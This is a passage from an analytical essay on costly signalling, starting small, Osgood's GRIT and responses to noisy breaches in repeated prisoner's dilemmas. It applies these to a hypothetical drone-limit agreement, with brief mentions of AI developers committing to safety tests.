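Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. Each session had 24 to 43 separate two-round games. In each game, the experimenters paired players at random and made each one either a conditional cooperator or an opportunist. In the second round, a conditional cooperator earned $1 from mutual cooperation and $0.67 from betraying its partner, and an opportunist earned the reverse. Mutual defection paid $0.33, and a betrayed player got nothing. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was a conditional cooperator, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and said how confident they were.

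The players responded to the stakes in the direction Kydd's model predicts. Both types cooperated less in the first round as its stakes rose, but opportunists tended to stop cooperating at lower stakes. Conditional cooperators made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Accordingly, a cooperative move raised players' trust more when the stakes were higher. Pairs of conditional cooperators were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first round's stakes were intermediate.

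However, they cooperated far less often than the model predicts. In theory, such pairs should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all trust levels combined, the highest cooperation rate at any stakes was just over 40 per cent. At the highest trust level, the highest rate was 54 per cent. At the lowest trust level, pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at intermediate stakes.

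Some of this caution was a mistake. Conditional cooperators defected in 43 per cent of the first rounds in which cooperation was the better choice, given how the other players behaved. With high trust and a first round worth 0.6 of the second, cooperating in the first round earned an average of $0.91 over the game, compared with $0.65 for defecting. Yoder and Haynes found that the players who defected in such situations were also slower to trust a partner who had cooperated. These players guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Players did not change their behaviour much with practice.

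These results bear on offensive realism, the view that states must assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes reject it as an account of what rational states should do, but think it may describe how some people behave. Officials might reason more carefully than students. But a player betrayed in the second round lost only the 33 cents that mutual defection would have paid, and people may be even more reluctant to take the first step when betrayal can do lasting damage.

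### Four kinds of cost

In Kydd's model, a signal is costly because the other side may exploit it, but signals can also be costly in other ways. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Quek adds two more kinds of cost by asking whether a party bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the party does afterward.

A party ties its hands when it accepts a penalty that applies only if it later breaks its promise. For example, an AI developer could sign a contract that requires it to pay a large sum if it releases a system without running the agreed tests. A developer that intends to run the tests can accept almost any penalty, so insisting on a small one invites suspicion.

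A sunk cost is one that a party pays now and cannot recover whatever it does later, such as the cost of building a laboratory where foreign inspectors can examine its drones. A sunk cost separates the two types only if a conditional cooperator gains more from being trusted than an opportunist does. In the last round of the earlier example, trust is worth 4 to either type, so no sunk cost would separate them. But suppose the agreement has no end, the discount factor is 0.9 and any breach ends cooperation for good. Trust is then worth 40 to a conditional cooperator and at most 20 to an opportunist, so only the conditional cooperator would pay a sunk cost of 30 to be trusted.

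A party also bears instalment costs whatever it does, though only later. For example, a government might agree to fund a permanent team of inspectors on its territory. Others may discount this signal, partly because the payments are in the future and partly because the government might stop making them.

A reducible cost is one that a party pays now and can recover by keeping its word. A developer could deposit money with a third party, which would return it once an outside laboratory confirmed that the developer had run the tests it promised. Doing part of the work of compliance in advance has a similar effect. A state that retrains its forces to fight without autonomous drones will find it easier to honour a limit on them later.

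Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory. The threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
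|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made the threat more credible at the low level. Quek suggests that a small cost of the other kinds may look half-hearted. But the advantage of reducible costs may be smaller than it seems. A cost of zero is the same whatever its kind, yet its ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the descriptions probably affected the answers. At the highest cost, tied hands and reducible costs did about equally well.

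Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) put similar questions to members of the Israeli parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs persuaded them that a country was resolved to fight, but how strongly they did so depended on the politician's general outlook on foreign policy. A government that sends a costly signal may therefore convince some officials on the other side but not others.

### Why peaceful intentions may be harder to prove

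Both studies tested signals of resolve, and a promise of restraint may be harder to back up. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that an honest state can generally prove it is determined to fight over a disputed asset more easily than it can prove it is harmless, and he gives three reasons.

A weak but rising state has good reason to cooperate until it is strong, even if its aims are hostile, so its current conduct is little guide to what it will do later. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, whose cooperation with American-led institutions was consistent with peaceful aims and also with a wish to keep growing without opposition. Signals of resolve don't have this problem, because a rising state that is willing to fight now will be more willing when it is stronger.

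Kydd's model can show the effect. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a 20 per cent chance of a conditional cooperator and a betrayal payoff of 0, the rival will be strong enough by the second round to gain 15 rather than 5 from betraying the state. An opportunistic rival will then copy any first step with α below 2.33, while a conditional cooperator will refuse any step above 2, so no step can separate them. If the rival would gain only 10, a step between 1.5 and 2 would still separate them. This fits Yoder and Haynes's 2020 view that reassurance remains possible in theory when power is shifting, but the example also shows that there are limits.

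Signals of peaceful intent also tend to weaken honest states. A leader who sincerely vows in public to defend a territory loses nothing by making the vow, but a state that cuts its army or passes up a chance to expand becomes more vulnerable, possibly to third parties as well, even if it never wanted to attack anyone. If this makes honest states reluctant to send strong signals, a dishonest state only has to imitate weak ones.

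Public promises may be weak evidence of a leader's intentions. Yoder argues that a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for going back on a concession to an adversary, and cites experiments in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. A leader also can't easily bind successors, which matters more for reassurance over many years than for a threat in a short crisis.

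Yoder's remaining reason is that observers often can't tell which issues a state cares about most. A rival that accepts a limit on drones may have modest aims, or it may simply care more about missiles. A hostile rival will want others to think that it behaves well on the issues they value most and badly on trivial ones. In bargaining, a state has more reason to be honest about its priorities, because it wants the largest concessions on the issues that matter most to it.

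Yoder doesn't claim that reassurance is impossible. His argument about the sacrifices it requires seems strongest for military restraint, where the narrow range in the example with a betrayal payoff of −20 is consistent with it. The argument is weaker as a general claim, because he bases it on signals that other scholars have proposed, and they may have overlooked some that require less sacrifice.

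### Signals from domestic policy

Domestic reforms may reveal a government's intentions with less risk than disarmament. When a state disarms, its safety depends heavily on whether its rival disarms too, but what it gains or loses from a domestic reform depends much less on the rival. A government too frightened to take even a small joint step with its rival can therefore still carry out a major reform at home. However, the reform is evidence about foreign policy only if the governments that dislike it are also more inclined to exploit agreements.

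Suppose each government in the drone negotiation could pass a law protecting engineers who report breaches of the limit. A government that intends to comply loses little by passing it, while one that intends to cheat risks exposure. If an opportunist's expected loss from the law is more than the 0.8 that trust was worth in the earlier example, only conditional cooperators will pass it. Passing the law gives the other side nothing to exploit, so the harm that a betrayal could do in the first round no longer matters.

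A domestic measure can reassure a liberal government even if the measure itself is not liberal. When the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, cracked down on his country's communists in 1958, American officials began to repair relations, though they had compared him to Hitler only months before. Mikhail Gorbachev's release of dissidents, a liberal measure, later helped to reassure Western governments about Soviet aims.

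But it is at least as hard to tell which issue lies behind a state's domestic actions. Nasser could have had reasons to suppress the communists that had nothing to do with the United States. A general commitment to peaceful policies can also put a state at a disadvantage. Kydd once suggested that leaders could bind themselves by publicly adopting a pacifist ideology, and Yoder replies that this would also limit how they could respond to hostile third parties. The most promising domestic signals for a safety agreement are probably laws that would make a breach of that particular agreement harder to hide.

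### Choosing in advance what a signal will mean

A costly signal normally works because the wrong type would lose too much by copying it. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception in which the weak type takes the costly action. In the model, a state may later have to defend something but doesn't yet know how much it will value it. Before it finds out, it commits to a rule that determines which visible and costly action, if any, it will take once it knows. It stays free to fight or back down if challenged.

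Since the state can't depart from its rule, it can't bluff, so its action has to be visible but no longer has to be expensive. The state can decide in advance which type will take the action, and it saves money by choosing the less likely type. Suppose the action is a military exercise that costs 1, and the state expects a 90 per cent chance that it will be resolved, meaning ready to fight. Holding the exercise only when it is resolved costs 0.9 on average, while holding it only when it is not resolved costs 0.1. Under the cheaper rule, the state shows that it is ready to fight by not holding an exercise.

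Sawada and colleagues find that a state with such a rule does better on average than one that chooses a costly action after learning its resolve, and that the rule doesn't make war more likely. A large enough penalty for backing down would work even better, but many states may be unable to create one, and a large penalty can push a reluctant state into a war. They suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce the rule. They cite the American system of military alert levels, which links threat levels to prearranged measures, as a partial precedent.

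The model is about resolve, so it doesn't show that the same method would work for peaceful intent. A law could, for example, require a developer to announce publicly whenever it skipped an agreed safety test, so that silence would indicate compliance. But an opportunist would have a reason to skip the announcement too, so the law would reassure nobody unless an outside body could trigger the announcement. The state in the model also chooses its rule before it knows its own type, whereas a government in the middle of a negotiation usually knows whether it means to keep its word. The idea may be more useful for an agreement meant to outlast the leaders who sign it, since they don't know what their successors will want.

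## How much should be risked at the start?

A government that doesn't know its rival well may be unable to judge how large a first step like the one in Kydd's model should be. It could begin with a commitment so small that betrayal would do little harm, and add to it each time the rival keeps its word. Or it could announce a bold concession, make it without waiting for a deal, and see whether the rival makes a concession in return.

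### Drawing out an impatient opportunist

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a relationship where one side sets the stakes each round and the other chooses to cooperate or betray. A betrayal ends the game. In the drone negotiation, the minister's state might propose a limit that covers 10 per cent of each side's fleet in the first round and more in later rounds. Suppose that for each percentage point covered, the rival gets a payoff of 1 in every round it cooperates and a one-time payoff of 2 if it betrays.

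With the stakes at 10, an opportunist gets 20 by betraying at once. If it waits one round, it gets 10 now and a prize next round, weighted by its discount factor.

| Growth of stakes per round | Betray now | Wait one round (discount factor 0.4) | Wait one round (discount factor 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18 | 28 |
| 20% | 20 | 19.6 | 31.6 |
| 50% | 20 | 22 | 37 |

If the stakes are s and grow at a rate g each round, an opportunist with a discount factor of 0.4 is indifferent between betraying now and waiting one more round when 2s = s + 0.4 × 2s(1 + g), which makes g 25 per cent. If the stakes grow more slowly than that, it betrays immediately, when it can do the least harm. If they grow faster, it gains more by waiting another round, so it behaves well until growth slows and then betrays when the stakes are at or near their highest. A state that raises the stakes too quickly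 therefore loses the protection of starting small.

An opportunist with a discount factor of 0.9 waits in all three cases. Even if the stakes stayed at 10 forever, lasting cooperation would be worth 100 to it. Hua and Watson would call this party a good type, as they would anyone here with a discount factor of at least 0.5. That is reasonable as long as the agreement has no end and the prize for betrayal stays at 2 per point. But the party's good conduct doesn't show what it would do for a larger prize. If the prize were 12 per point, this party would eventually betray, and the stakes would have to grow by less than 1.9 per cent a round for it to do so early. At that rate, going from 1 per cent of the fleet to all of it would take 251 rounds, or about 125 years with two rounds a year, compared with 21 rounds at 25 per cent growth.

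### The price of caution

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) and a 2002 paper by Watson study partners who raise the stakes over time. Hua and Watson summarise the main result as showing that good types can sustain cooperation, however rare they are, if the stakes start low enough. The table shows why, along with the drawback of starting low. It assumes that the state also gets 1 per point from cooperation, loses 20 per point if betrayed and has a discount factor of 0.9. The rival is either a conditional cooperator or the impatient opportunist above.

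| Opening | Value if rival is a conditional cooperator | Loss if rival is an opportunist | Minimum chance of a conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet at once | 1,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 1% of the fleet, growing 20% a round | 145 | 20 | 12% |
| 0.1% of the fleet, growing 20% a round | 40 | 2 | 5% |

Starting with 1 per cent of the fleet makes the agreement worth trying even with a rival that is probably an opportunist. It also loses most of the value of dealing with a conditional cooperator, because the full limit takes effect only after 26 rounds. A state that is more than 70 per cent confident that its rival is a conditional cooperator does better here by covering the whole fleet at once.

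The slow schedule also works only if the rival believes that the state will stick to it. If it does, every impatient opportunist betrays in the first round, so once a rival has kept its promise, the state knows that the rival is a conditional cooperator and has no reason to continue slowly. But an opportunist that expects the state to jump to the full limit in round two will wait, because waiting is worth 81 and betraying at 1 per cent is worth only 2.

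Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that the state, which sets the stakes, would never want to change partway through. In these plans, the opportunists with the most to gain from betrayal betray first, and others follow as the stakes rise. The stakes reach their maximum once the last opportunist has gone. The plan can't leave all the betrayals to the end, because the state would anticipate them and repeat the previous stage instead. When betrayal costs the state more than any opportunist gains, as a serious breach of a safety agreement might, the state would prefer to expose every opportunist in the first round, but it would later want to change that plan.

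*Cooperation in Community Interaction Without InformationFlows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) gives another reason to start small. In its model, people can leave a partner they have cheated and find a new one who doesn't know about it. Ray's summary is that new partners test each other first, and that cooperation is possible because some people are short-sighted. Because of those people, nobody fully trusts a newcomer, so a cheat who moves on has to be tested again. *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023) considers the danger that two partners will agree to skip the slow start, which removes the penalty for cheating in other partnerships. Uncertainty about each other's patience gives the two partners their own reason to start slowly. This protection matters less between two rival governments, which cannot replace each other, than for a company that can take its business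 to another country.

### Experiments with rising stakes

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. Players could keep tokens or pass them to their partner, who got three times as many. The total at stake was fixed, and a computer randomly divided it between the two rounds. Pairs earned the most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first round.

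In *Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), both players proposed how to split the stakes between rounds, and the computer used one of the two proposals. In two sessions, 44 people each played 20 games, with a new partner for every game. The share of players who usually put more into the second round rose from 36 per cent in the first six games to 54 per cent in the last six. In a longer session of 40 games, it rose from 45 to 64 per cent. During the last ten of the 20 games, players who chose their own stakes earned about 10 per cent more than those whose stakes were set at random.

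Players who chose their split earned more than players who received one by chance, partly because random splits were often bad. But when the split was roughly even, those who had chosen it still earned about 19 per cent more. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that players learned something about their partner from the proposals. A player who asked for a 40–60 split and got 50–50 could tell that the partner had asked for an even split. In the last ten games, players who learned that their partner also wanted a balanced split were 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round than players who learned that their partner wanted something quite different. Over all 20 games there was no clear effect. If the effect in the later games is real, a rival's response to a proposed schedule may be informative before anyone has kept or broken a promise.

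In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) tested whether people do better when they can start with a little trust than when they must choose between full trust and none. They ran 48 sessions with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. One player, the sender, chose how far to trust a receiver, who then returned the trust or defaulted. Each game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after every round, and the receivers' payoffs shrank by a third each round, which gave them an effective discount factor of 0.5. Senders could choose no, low, medium or high trust in half the sessions, and only no or high trust in the rest. One of the eight receivers in every session was a computer that always returned trust.

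The table gives joint earnings on a scale where 0 is what the players would get with no trust and 1 is what they would get with full cooperation.

| Conditions | Small steps possible | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Betrayal costs the sender more | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Cooperation pays the sender less | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation pays less and three more receivers are computers that always default | 0.13 | 0.01 |

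Small steps helped only in the last case, where distrust was worst, and they reduced joint earnings in the baseline. The differences in the two middle cases were not statistically significant. The drone example follows the same pattern, with caution worthwhile only if the state's confidence is below 70 per cent. In the baseline, small steps considerably reduced receivers' earnings but made no significant difference to senders' earnings, and a government may not mind if caution mainly reduces its rival's gains.

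Small steps did not help even in the sessions where betrayal cost more. In those sessions, a sender who chose high trust got −20 instead of 0 if the receiver defaulted, but most senders in the all-or-nothing game trusted anyway. Enough receivers were honest to make that a reasonable bet. These betrayals were mild, though, since a student lost only some money and played the next game with a new partner.

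A small test can reveal little about the other party's intentions. In the baseline, human receivers returned low trust 59 per cent of the time in the first round, but high trust only 24 per cent of the time. Many said in a questionnaire that they had imitated the honest computer in the hope of being trusted with more. By Bayes' rule, a sender who saw low trust returned should have raised their estimate of the chance that they were facing that computer from 12.5 per cent to only about 19 per cent. Seeing high trust returned should have raised it to about 38 per cent.

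Receivers also reciprocated high trust more often when smaller steps were unavailable. Kartal and colleagues suggest that testing may signal distrust and so make people less willing to be honest, or may lead them to think harder about their own payoffs. Officials presumably think about their payoffs already, but they can resent being tested.

Gradual steps seem to work better where nobody wants to cheat. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which a group does only as well as its weakest contributor. Groups coordinated best at high stakes when the stakes had risen gradually. This is good evidence for starting small when each of two parties would cooperate if the other did but fears the other won't, as in the assurance game.

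### Osgood's announced concessions

Even a small reciprocal deal requires the two sides to agree on something, which they may be unable to do in a bitter conflict. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed an alternative called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). A Macmillan psychology textbook presents it as a possible way out of conflicts in which each side has come to expect only threats from the other.

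Under GRIT, a state first announces that it intends to reduce tension. It then names a specific step and when it will take it, and invites the other side to respond with a step of its own choosing. It carries out the step on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing, and may take several more before it gets a reply. The steps should be easy to verify. If the other side reciprocates, the next steps can be riskier. If the other side attacks or exploits the steps already taken, the state retaliates in proportion. Throughout, the state keeps its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional force to defend itself, so no single step can leave it helpless.

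Osgood's GRIT strategy requires one side to go first, which addresses a weakness of tit-for-tat. Once two tit-for-tat players are both defecting, each will keep copying the other's last move indefinitely. Under GRIT, one of them can break the pattern by cooperating, without claiming that the other has earned it.

In the payoffs used above, the state loses up to 100 if it makes a concession covering 5 per cent of the fleet and the rival doesn't reciprocate. Suppose a conditional cooperator is so suspicious that it replies only after three of these concessions, but then agrees to the full limit, worth 1,000. Ignoring the delay, the attempt is worthwhile if there is at least a 30 per cent chance that the rival is a conditional cooperator. A single concession covering half the fleet would lose the state 1,000 if the rival exploited it fully, so it would be justified only if the state were certain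 that the rival was a conditional cooperator. The bold steps a state can reasonably take are mainly those that look important but leave it nearly as safe as before. A rival may discount such steps because an opportunist could also take them at little risk.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory evidence on Osgood's recommendations in 1978 and found it largely favourable. In one later experiment, 96 people played 30 rounds against a simulated opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten. In the middle ten, the opponent either continued as before or announced and followed a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. In the last ten, it always cooperated. As predicted, people cooperated more with the conciliatory opponent, even when they moved second and could safely exploit it.

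Another experiment compared different levels of retaliation before an opponent began making honest promises to cooperate. When the opponent had answered penalties with equal retaliation, people cooperated more at first, but the effect faded. The experimenters thought it faded because the opponent never punished anyone who exploited its promises, which would support Osgood's view that conciliation needs retaliation behind it. But their evidence was mixed, because an opponent that had not retaliated at all was not significantly less effective at gaining cooperation. In both experiments, the conciliatory side was a program with nothing to lose, so the results show that ordinary people often reciprocate a sincere gesture but don't establish whether a government should risk making one.

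### The test-ban exchange of 1963

The best-known case outside the laboratory began on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when President John F. Kennedy called for a new attitude towards the Soviet Union in a speech at American University. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that talks on a test ban would soon open in Moscow. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said that he was stopping production of strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In October Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union.

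In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment". He argued that psychological gestures by one side had brought gestures from the other and reduced tension, much as GRIT predicts. He noted that progress slowed in the autumn, when Washington became less willing to take new initiatives.

The order of events fits Osgood's theory, but the events could have had other causes. The crisis over Cuba had badly frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. He had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke, so they can't have been a response to the speech. Both sides also gave up little. The United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and didn't immediately need another, and both countries were coming to rely more on missiles than on bombers. Underground testing continued after the treaty.

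The exchange involved little risk, which makes it poor proof of either side's intentions but may also be why it was possible. American instruments could detect a Soviet atmospheric test from far away, and Kennedy's pledge lapsed if anyone else tested, so the United States would have lost little if Khrushchev had accepted the concession and given nothing in return. The exchange is decent evidence that public gestures can help two governments reach an agreement they both already want, but much weaker evidence that gestures can change the mind of an opponent who wants to cheat.

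A state that pauses weapons testing may lose the ability to respond quickly, even if it keeps its weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large new series of tests. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April. Nearly three years of restraint had not shown that the Soviet Union would continue to hold back.

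### When there is no time to start small

Raising the stakes gradually takes many rounds, and a rapid shift in power may leave only a few. Suppose the rival will be much stronger in two years, so the full drone limit has to be in place after four more rounds. If the stakes grow by 25 per cent each round, they will grow only 2.4-fold in that time, so the limit would have to cover 41 per cent of the fleet at the start. The state would then lose about 820 if it were betrayed at the start, instead of 20. If the state starts lower and raises the stakes faster, the impatient opportunist will wait to betray it until the stakes are high.

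More frequent inspections help somewhat. With two rounds a year, raising the stakes from 1 per cent of the fleet to all of it at the break-even rate takes more than ten years. If the state could inspect and adjust the stakes every month, the same increase would take about six years. The rival's impatience and its gains from cooperation depend on elapsed time, so shorter rounds can't speed up the process without limit.

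A known deadline is a problem even if the rival's strength doesn't change. Kartal and colleagues point out that in a game with a fixed end, the future value of the relationship shrinks with each round, which weakens the incentive to keep raising the stakes. They cite an earlier experiment on employers and workers in which successful relationships had high wages and high effort from the beginning.

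The problem is worst when the rival's growing strength makes betrayal more profitable. If the gain from betraying the drone limit will double from 2 to 4 per point by the next round, the impatient opportunist will not reveal itself now unless it expects the stakes to fall by at least 37.5 per cent. Any schedule that starts small and grows will give it a reason to wait. The state then has to either act before the rival grows stronger to reduce the harm a betrayal could do, for example by building defences against the drones, or decide on the full commitment with roughly the information it already has.

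## How should an apparent breach be answered?

Suppose the two states have signed the drone limit, and the minister's monitors report that the rival has broken it. The rival may have cheated, but a local commander may instead have kept drones that his government had promised to withdraw, or the monitors may have miscounted. Game theorists call such errors noise, and noise can ruin an agreement even when both parties mean to keep it.

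### How one mistake spreads

Both states play tit-for-tat in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and the rival defects once by accident.

| Round | State | Rival | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects by accident | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Retaliates | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Retaliates | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Retaliates | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

The two keep taking turns to retaliate until there is another error. If the side due to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the side due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect in every round until a third error. In the long run the states spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each cooperates only half the time and earns an average of 2.25 a round instead of 3. This is true however rare the errors are,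 because rarer errors set off retaliation less often but also let it last longer.

Cooperation may take many years to fall to its long-run rate of 50 per cent. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that a state cooperates in round n is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ. With two rounds a year, the chance after ten years is 83 per cent if 1 per cent of moves go wrong, and 56 per cent if 5 per cent do.

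Matters are worse if the errors go only one way. Suppose both states play tit-for-tat using the monitoring system from the first section, which never misses a breach but gives a false alarm in a tenth of compliant rounds. Errors can then start retaliation but never end it. The chance that a given state cooperates falls to 39 per cent by round ten and 14 per cent by round twenty, and eventually both defect forever.

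### Breaking the chain

Generous tit-for-tat answers cooperation with cooperation, but forgives a defection with some fixed probability q. If q is too high, an opportunist will take advantage of it. By cheating once and then cooperating, the opportunist gains 2 immediately, but with probability 1 − q it meets retaliation in the next round and gets 0 instead of 3. If it gives both rounds equal weight, it gains nothing overall as long as 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most one-third. Cheating in every round yields an average of 1 + 4q, which is no better than steady cooperation if q is at most one-half, so one-third is the stricter limit. With a discount factor of 0.9 that limit falls to 26 per cent, and with a discount factor of 2/3 it falls to zero, which rules out forgiveness.

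If each side has a one-third chance of overlooking a breach, an accident leads the two sides to retaliate twice in total, on average. When 1 per cent of moves go wrong, two players this generous cooperate 97 per cent of the time and score 2.97 a round. The forgiveness has to be unpredictable, because a rival that could tell when the state would overlook a breach would wait and cheat then.

A contrite player accepts one retaliation for its own mistake and doesn't retaliate in turn. This ends the quarrel in the round after the error, and a cheat can't exploit it. But the player must know that it made the mistake. If the rival complied and the state's monitors wrongly reported a breach, the rival has nothing to be contrite about and will regard the state's response as unprovoked.

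Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. If both sides use it and the rival defects by accident, the rival gets 5 and defects again, while the state gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation. The strategy restores cooperation quickly after an accident, but it is a poor deterrent with these payoffs. A rival that cheats deliberately gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, but gets most of it sooner, so any opportunist that discounts the future at all will cheat.

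Two states can also agree that any breach will lead to a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection, after which both resume cooperating. Each round of mutual defection lowers the cheater's payoff by 2. Cancelling the gain from cheating takes two rounds if the discount factor is 0.9, though one is nearly enough, and three rounds if it is 0.6.

The table compares how each rule recovers from one accident and how much it earns per round against an exploiter in the long run, assuming no further errors.

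| Rule | Recovery after an accident | Exploiter, betrayal yields 0 | Exploiter, betrayal costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | None until another error | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | Two retaliations on average | 0.67 | −6 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| Two rounds of retaliation | Two rounds of mutual defection | 0.67 | −6 |

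### What the computer tournaments found

Tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, in which people submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat won the first against 13 other entries. It won again in a field of 63, although the entrants now knew the earlier result. Axelrod argued that it succeeded partly because it never defected first, retaliated promptly and would return to cooperation afterwards.

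In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. It benefited from friendly opponents, since the programs cooperated 75 per cent of the time on average and many of their designers had planned for rules like tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten.

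A program by Otto Borufsen, which had won 31 per cent of the runs without noise, came tenth with noise, ahead of tit-for-tat. It behaves much like tit-for-tat but has ways of escaping from alternation and mutual defection. Every 25 moves it also checks whether its opponent seems random or hopelessly uncooperative, and if so it starts defecting. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the test with noise was somewhat unfair to all the entrants, because nobody had told them to expect errors.

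Theorists had known about tit-for-tat's weakness for decades. The philosopher Patrick Grim describes a 1992 result by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in which successful rules spread through a population whose members made random errors, and generous tit-for-tat eventually took over.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared three of the remedies. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Win-stay lose-shift did not do reliably well.

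More generosity is not always better. The winner of Knight and colleagues' tournament with noise cooperated 61 per cent of the time, a little less than the average of 65 per cent. A program can win a tournament partly by exploiting weak entries, which is of little use to a state with one rival, but the result shows that the best degree of forgiveness depends on who else is playing.

### How people respond to noise

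In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that accidental errors reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner could overcome this effect. The players in that study faced a fixed rule. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, published in 2012, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber used an experiment to study the rules people choose for themselves.

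In one experiment, 384 people at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. The computer reversed each move with probability 1/8 in the main sessions, and with probability 1/16 or not at all in others. Players knew when the computer had reversed their own move, but couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

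Players cooperated 32 per cent of the time when the benefit was 3 points, where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49 to 61 per cent of the time at the higher benefits. A moderate rate of errors did surprisingly little harm. With a benefit of 8 points, the cooperation rate was 78 per cent without errors, 82 per cent with an error rate of 1/16 and 59 per cent with a rate of 1/8.

Noise made people slower to retaliate. In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, players cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time just after their partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without noise. After cooperation had broken down, they tried it again in 18 to 33 per cent of the following rounds, compared with 6 to 28 per cent without noise. The evidence is therefore clearer for lenience (not retaliating at the first defection) than for forgiveness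 (returning to cooperation after retaliating).

Few people used tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. Under the most common cooperative rules, people either retaliated for one or two rounds after two defections in a row, or gave up on cooperation after two or three defections. No single rule accounted for more than 30 per cent of play under any conditions, and many people always defected. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful rules were lenient and many were also forgiving. People who always defected earned the most where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. A 2016 replication of the study succeeded, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

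Waiting for a second defection makes sense with a partner who has a good record. Suppose a player thinks a new partner is equally likely to be someone who always tries to cooperate or someone who always tries to defect, and one move in eight comes out as the opposite of what was intended. If the partner defects in the first round, the chance that it is a cooperator is 12.5 per cent. If it cooperates three times and then defects, the chance that it is a cooperator is 98 per cent.

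But that calculation leaves out opportunists, who build up a good record in order to exploit it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an opportunist whose partner retaliates only after two defections in a row can cheat every other round and earn an average of 4. The partner averages 1.5, or −8.5 if it loses 20 from each betrayal. A state that overlooks a first breach should therefore count breaches over a long period, including isolated ones. An alternating record can also come from a change in the other party's type, which calls for a different response.

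### Retaliating when nobody cheated

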